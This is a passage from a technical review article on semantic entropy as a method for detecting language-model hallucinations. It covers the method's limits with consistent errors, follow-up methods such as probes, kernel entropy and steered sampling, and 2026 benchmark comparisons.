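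The authors did compare both models' judgements with those of people, and reported good agreement. The objection also applies less to the biography test, since people labelled the claims and DeBERTa did the grouping. The result of that test suggests the method's success does not depend on GPT-4's grading, although the test covers far fewer answers.

Verspoor also said in Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?* that the study "only covers one little corner of this space".

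### Claims about honesty and oversight

According to the *Nature* paper, a system can use the score to withhold an answer, warn the user or look up more information. In the blog post's words, a low score makes a user "moderately confident" of having ruled out a careless error.

Earlier research had found that language models can often predict which questions they will get wrong. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that models are even better at this than those findings suggested, but "don't know they know what they don't know". In other words, a model's repeated answers reveal its uncertainty better than its reply when asked directly whether a claim is true. The biography test supports this, because resampling worked better than asking directly. But consistent answers can still mislead, so this does not show that the model is honest.

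The authors claim progress on "a portion of the problem" of scalable oversight, because the method can expose false answers that a human supervisor would find plausible. They suggest extending the method by rephrasing questions or changing the questions' assumptions, as a kind of cross-examination. This could support debate, a proposed form of oversight in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. The study did not test either idea.

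Kuhn and his co-authors state in the Nature study that the method does not guarantee factuality, because it does not help when a model's outputs are systematically bad. In the 2023 paper, Kuhn and colleagues similarly warn that their method does not protect against deception. They write that combining probabilistic methods with language models' own judgements will matter more once models can deceive.

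### Consistent errors

If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in all ten of its answers, the answers form one cluster with a share of 1, and the entropy is −1 × log 1, which is zero. Ten answers of "Canberra" would also score zero, so no threshold can separate the two cases. Taking more samples helps only if the model sometimes gives a different answer.

The three causes that the *Nature* study excludes can all produce this pattern. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines it as a self-consistent error, in which the model's main answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning as that answer. The samples use a temperature of 0.5, so some of these wrong answers might vary at a higher temperature.

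Phillips and colleagues found many such cases. When Qwen answered TriviaQA questions, a substantial fraction of its answers, both correct and false, had a semantic entropy near zero. The classifier often gave the false ones a higher risk score.

These cases limit how far a system can lower its error rate by refusing to answer. If 60 of 100 questions score zero and nine of those answers are wrong, even the strictest usable threshold leaves an error rate of 15%. Phillips and colleagues found such a limit when Ministral answered the biomedical questions in BioASQ. Methods based on entropy alone could not reduce the error rate to 15% unless the system refused nearly every question. Adding the classifier's score made lower error rates possible, but the classifier needs labelled answers.

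In the University of Oxford's press release for the study, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, Farquhar said that the method will not catch consistent mistakes. He added that the most dangerous failures come when a system does something bad but is "confident and systematic". The release does not quote Kuhn.

### Errors that follow from earlier errors

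Long answers may produce confident errors in another way. Chakrabarti (2026) argues in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that after a model writes a false claim, it builds on that claim. It can then make further false claims while its uncertainty stays low.

Chakrabarti tested semantic entropy on long answers from four Qwen3 models. A Claude model with web search identified the claims that lacked support. For each of these claims, Chakrabarti took 25 separate answers to the original prompt, and DeBERTa judged whether each answer supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The claim's score was the entropy of the shares of answers in these three categories. The table compares the first unsupported claim in an answer with the unsupported claims directly after it.

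| Model | Mean entropy, first unsupported claim | Mean entropy, those directly after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.365 | 0.264 | −28% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.296 | 0.204 | −31% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.306 | 0.203 | −33% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.255 | 0.167 | −34% |

The later claims had lower scores in all four models, and there were nearly four times as many of them (10,900 against 2,858). It would be a serious problem if a detector warned least about the most common errors. But the comparison leaves out true claims, so it does not show how well the score separates true claims from false ones. Chakrabarti does not claim to outperform existing detectors.

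The design may also account for some of the drop. If none of the 25 answers mentions a claim, DeBERTa should put them all in the "neither" group and the entropy will be zero, even if the model would be unsure when asked about the claim. Minor details late in an answer seem especially likely to go unmentioned. The biography method avoids this by asking about each claim directly. But its prompts include the earlier text, so if that text contains an error, all the new answers might agree with it and the entropy would again be low.

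### A test on medical questions

According to the ethics statement in the 2023 paper, the method could reduce harm in cases such as medical questions, but systematic mistakes in measuring or communicating uncertainty could cause "unfounded and misplaced confidence". The statement recommends extensive testing in each setting before anyone relies on the method.

In *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) tested the method on 1,670 questions from the membership examinations of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. GPT-4o answered each question ten times. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.62 for perplexity. On 105 questions whose answers specialists graded by hand, the figures were 0.97 and 0.57.

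The preprint *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy* breaks down the specialists' grades by number of clusters. When all ten answers fell into one cluster, the specialists judged about 90% of the cluster answers correct. With two clusters, they judged only 11% correct. The score therefore separated correct answers from incorrect ones sharply, but it missed the errors in about one in ten of the fully consistent answers.

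The 0.97 figure warrants some caution because the specialists found the clustering fully correct for only 30% of the questions and may have graded the two methods by different standards. When there is only one cluster, the study's rules select the same answer for both methods. The automatic grader scored both at 86% in these cases, but the specialists scored them at 90% for semantic entropy and 57% for perplexity. If their standards did differ, 0.97 and 0.57 are not directly comparable. The result on the full set does not have this problem, though perplexity is a fairly weak baseline.

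Penny-Dimri and colleagues' study is not independent of the method's inventors. Kossen and Gal, but not Kuhn, co-wrote it, and OATML lists it among its publications.

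## Objections to the method's cost, clustering and sampling, and the methods that answer them

Besides missing consistent errors, semantic entropy has three practical weaknesses. It needs several answers to every question, it sorts them with a yes-or-no test, and it counts only the meanings that appear in the sample. Later papers propose a remedy for each. Kuhn co-wrote none of them, but two of his *Nature* co-authors, Kossen and Gal, worked on two of them.

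### Cost

Generating five to ten answers to a question takes roughly five to ten times as much computation as generating one. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) tried to predict semantic entropy from a single answer.

They used a probe, a small classifier whose input is one of the hidden states that the model's layers produce at every token. It computes

P(high semantic entropy) = σ(w · h + b)

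where h is the hidden state, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1.

To train the probe, the team recorded the hidden state from one answer to each training question. They then sampled ten more answers to each question, computed the discrete semantic entropy and labelled it high or low, choosing the cut-off that made the values within each group as similar as possible. Training requires this repeated sampling but no reference answers. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer per question. It can also use the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model starts to answer, though this is slightly less accurate.

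The probes distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95 on short answers. To check that they were not relying on superficial features of the questions, the team gave Llama 2 7B the background passages for TriviaQA. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had been trained without passages.

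The obvious alternative for detecting wrong answers is a probe trained directly on answers labelled right or wrong. The two probes performed about equally well on question sets included in training. On sets left out of training, the entropy probe had a higher average AUROC for every model, by 0.02 to 0.11. The models were from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3 families. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model's uncertainty is a property of the model itself, so its hidden states should reflect uncertainty more directly than they reflect truth.

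In these tests, the probes came close to full sampling but did not match it. More recently, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 error detectors on the same generated answers, and the probe beat semantic entropy on question answering. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored 0.81 and semantic entropy scored 0.62. The probe also did better with two Qwen3 models, and the two methods tied with a smaller Llama. The benchmark used only five samples per question, which may explain the result. An entropy computed from five answers is rough, and a probe trained on many questions may average out some of the noise.

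Probes require a model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to their models usually withhold. For those models, one way to reduce computation is to estimate the entropy from fewer answers. The Bayesian estimator in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* needed 41% fewer answers on average to reach the same performance.

### Clustering

In the *Nature* study's BSkyB example, the model was right every time, but GPT-3.5 put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different clusters. The entailment test separates them because the full date implies the year but not vice versa. Of the three sampled answers printed in the paper, two give the full date and one gives only the year. Shares of 2/3 and 1/3 give an entropy of 0.64, the same as if the model had answered "1998" twice and "1989" once. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the distinction between a day and a year would matter for some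 questions, so clustering has to take account of context.

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, replaced the yes-or-no test with degrees of similarity. They enter the similarity of every pair of answers in a square matrix K and scale it so that its diagonal entries add up to 1. The uncertainty is the matrix's von Neumann entropy, a quantity from quantum physics:

−Tr(K log K) = −Σ λ log λ, summed over the eigenvalues λ of K

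Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The eigenvalues of K are never negative and add up to 1, so they work like probabilities in the formula. For two answers with similarity a, the diagonal entries of K are 1/2, the other two are a/2, and the eigenvalues are (1 + a)/2 and (1 − a)/2.

| Similarity a | Eigenvalues | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same meaning) | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.56 |
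| 0 (unrelated) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 |

Semantic entropy allows only the first and last rows for two equally likely answers.

DeBERTa compares each pair of answers in both directions. Each direction earns 1 point for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The two BSkyB dates should score 1.5 out of 2. The heat kernel, a formula for how heat spreads through a network, then turns the scores into similarities, so two answers can also count as similar if both resemble a third. If the heat spreads for one unit of time, the entropy is 0.09 for a pair with the same meaning, 0.19 for a pair that scores 1.5 and 0.69 for a contradictory pair.

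Nikitin and colleagues proved that semantic entropy is a special case of their measure. If answers in the same cluster count as fully similar and answers in different clusters count as unrelated, K splits into one block per cluster. With suitable scaling, each block has a single non-zero eigenvalue equal to the cluster's probability, and the formula reduces to semantic entropy.

They then tested 12 models on the five question sets from the *Nature* study. The heat-kernel version had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 72% of the 60 combinations, and a version that also used the cluster probabilities did so in 77%. The heat kernel raised the average AUROC across question sets from 0.70 to 0.79 for Llama 2 70B Chat, and from 0.75 to 0.79 for Falcon 40B Instruct.

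Some of this gain may come from weak clustering in the baseline. Nikitin's team used DeBERTa to form the clusters, whereas the *Nature* study's main experiment used GPT-3.5. All 12 models belong to the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, which are now old. The method still needs ten answers per question, and it does not address consistent errors.

### Sampling

A small sample can miss a meaning that the model would quite often produce. Raising the temperature makes answers more varied, but much of the variation is in wording. Aichberger and colleagues, at Johannes Kepler University Linz, instead steer the model towards different meanings. Their method starts from one ordinary answer and gives every possible replacement of one of its tokens three scores:

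1. How much the original token contributes to the meaning. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", "Einstein" matters more than "proposed".
2. How far the replacement would change the meaning. To estimate the first two scores, the program gives DeBERTa the answer paired with itself and calculates which changes would push its verdict towards "contradiction".
3. How probable the language model considers the replacement at that point, which guards against nonsense.

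The program averages the scores, makes the highest-ranked replacement, discards everything after it and lets the model finish the sentence. It repeats this with the next replacement on the list until it has enough answers.

Forcing unlikely tokens into the text would exaggerate the model's uncertainty, so the method corrects for this with importance sampling, which weights each steered answer in proportion to the probability of its forced token. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.05, the answer gets one-twentieth the weight of an ordinary sample.

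On CoQA, ten steered answers contained 74% more clusters than ten ordinary ones. Steering also took 15% to 33% less computation, depending on the question set, because the model reuses the start of the first answer. The table shows average AUROC over four sizes of OPT, the model family that Kuhn used in 2023. The table separates the effect of steering from the effect of the corrected estimator, which weights each cluster by its probability.

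| Question set | 2023 estimator, ordinary sampling | Corrected estimator, ordinary sampling | Corrected estimator, steered sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| CoQA | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Most of the improvement comes from the estimator. Steering adds nothing on CoQA, about 0.01 on TriviaQA and 0.07 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA result is the least secure because the answers are full sentences, which are hard to grade by word overlap. An answer counted as correct only if its overlap with a true reference exceeded its overlap with any false one by 0.5, and true and false answers to the same question often share many words. The authors report that steering still helped under other grading rules. They tested only OPT models, which date from 2022.

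### The theoretical objection

Aichberger and colleagues also charge that the 2023 paper introduced semantic entropy "without proper theoretical grounding". They supply a derivation from the standard theory of uncertainty in classifiers. Let w be the model's weights and w′ any other weights that might be the true ones, given the training data. The total uncertainty about the meaning c of an answer to a question x is then

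H(p(c | x, w)) + average over w′ of KL(p(c | x, w) ‖ p(c | x, w′))

The first term is semantic entropy, the entropy of the model's own distribution over meanings. The second uses KL divergence to measure how far the model's distribution is from the plausible alternatives.

The derivation supports Kuhn's definition but shows that it covers only part of the total. For the model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital, the first term is zero, but the second could still be large if other models that fit the training data answered "Canberra". The second term could in principle expose some consistent errors, but it is very hard to estimate for models with billions of parameters, and Aichberger's team left it to future work.

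### Ambiguity and ignorance

A question with several right answers can also produce a high score. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the size of a criminal jury, which has at least four right answers (6, 7, 12 and 15) because jurisdictions differ. A model that has learned all four and gives each equally often has a semantic entropy of log 4, or 1.39, the same as a model that picks one of four numbers at random. Kuhn's earlier CLAM procedure would handle the first case with a clarifying question about which jurisdiction the user means.

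Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from the question or the data aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge epistemic. Aichberger labels semantic entropy aleatoric because the derivation takes the model as given, but the label does not explain why that model's answers vary. Nikitin and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the *Nature* study, assume that both kinds are present and "do not attempt to disambiguate them", since both lead to errors.

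Pawar's team at the bank BNY tested a score designed to isolate epistemic uncertainty, and it performed almost the same as ordinary semantic entropy. On AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions, the two scored 0.615 and 0.623 with GPT-5.4. Semantic entropy also did better on AmbigQA than on most of the other question sets, so ambiguity does not seem to be its main problem in these tests.

### Rankings in 2026

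The BNY study tests the most recent models of the 2026 comparisons: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. It covers detectors that use only a model's answers and token probabilities. The table shows AUROC for GPT-5.4.

| Task | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | TopK | CoCoA | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 | 0.580 | 0.714 |
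| AmbigQA | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.670 | 0.629 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 | 0.694 | 0.630 |
| HotpotQA (several facts to combine) | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.681 | 0.720 |
| SQuAD | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 | 0.621 | 0.660 |
| Questions on long documents | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.725 | 0.625 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.770 | 0.808 |

The graded-similarity score is a von Neumann entropy, like Nikitin's. For GPT-5.4, TopK measures how much the model's average confidence in its tokens varies across answers. CoCoA multiplies the improbability of the main answer by its average difference in meaning from the samples. Stacked is a classifier that combines semantic and token-based measures and needs labelled examples from the same task.

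Semantic entropy was close to chance on four of the seven tasks, mainly because the ten answers often formed a single cluster even when the model was wrong. This happened for 39% of the wrong answers on AmbigQA and 99% of those on the financial summaries. Token probabilities helped with some of these cases. Among single-cluster answers, the typical TopK score was higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven tasks, but the scores overlapped a good deal.

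The clustering may have made the results worse. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer to a list of numbers representing its meaning and merged answers whose lists were similar enough, instead of using an entailment test. In one of their examples, the correct answer is 15 December 2022 and the model gives 15 December 2021. Their method can easily treat two dates that differ in one digit as similar, whereas an entailment test should separate them. The graded score used the same lists without clustering and did far better on the summaries and the cheques. This supports the objection to hard clusters, though there was no such gain for GPT-4.1-mini on the summaries.

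Across 26 combinations of model and task, Stacked ranked first or tied for first in 11, CoCoA in seven and TopK in five. A purely semantic score led in only one. The samples were small, with at most 200 questions per task and 30 on long documents. On every task, the leader's margin of error overlapped with that of at least one rival.

Li and colleagues included detectors that use hidden states. The next table gives average AUROC over eight question-answering datasets. Self-evaluation prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true, and SAPLMA is a classifier trained on hidden states from labelled answers.

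| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.661 | 0.697 | 0.647 | 0.625 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.810 | 0.658 | 0.648 | 0.729 |
| SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

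Semantic entropy ranked between 11th and 16th of the 17 scores in the full comparison. It trailed length-normalised entropy, which it was designed to improve on. These results conflict with the tests by Phillips and colleagues, in which semantic entropy scored 0.75 to 0.88 on TriviaQA with models of similar size. Part of the gap may arise because the benchmark used five samples instead of ten, and because its average includes multiple-choice questions, where answers vary little in wording. SAPLMA also had the advantage of training on examples from each set it was tested on.

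Semantic entropy did worse still in *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), where it tended to rate correct answers as more uncertain than wrong ones. Self-evaluation did best, with an AUROC of 0.688. The study used 600 answers from four models with only 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. It also pooled three subject areas whose error rates differed by a factor of up to 37, so differences between subjects could explain some of the reversal.

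In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in five languages. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states outperformed semantic entropy and another sampling method. But a classifier trained only on English did poorly in other languages, and needed labelled examples in the new language to do better.
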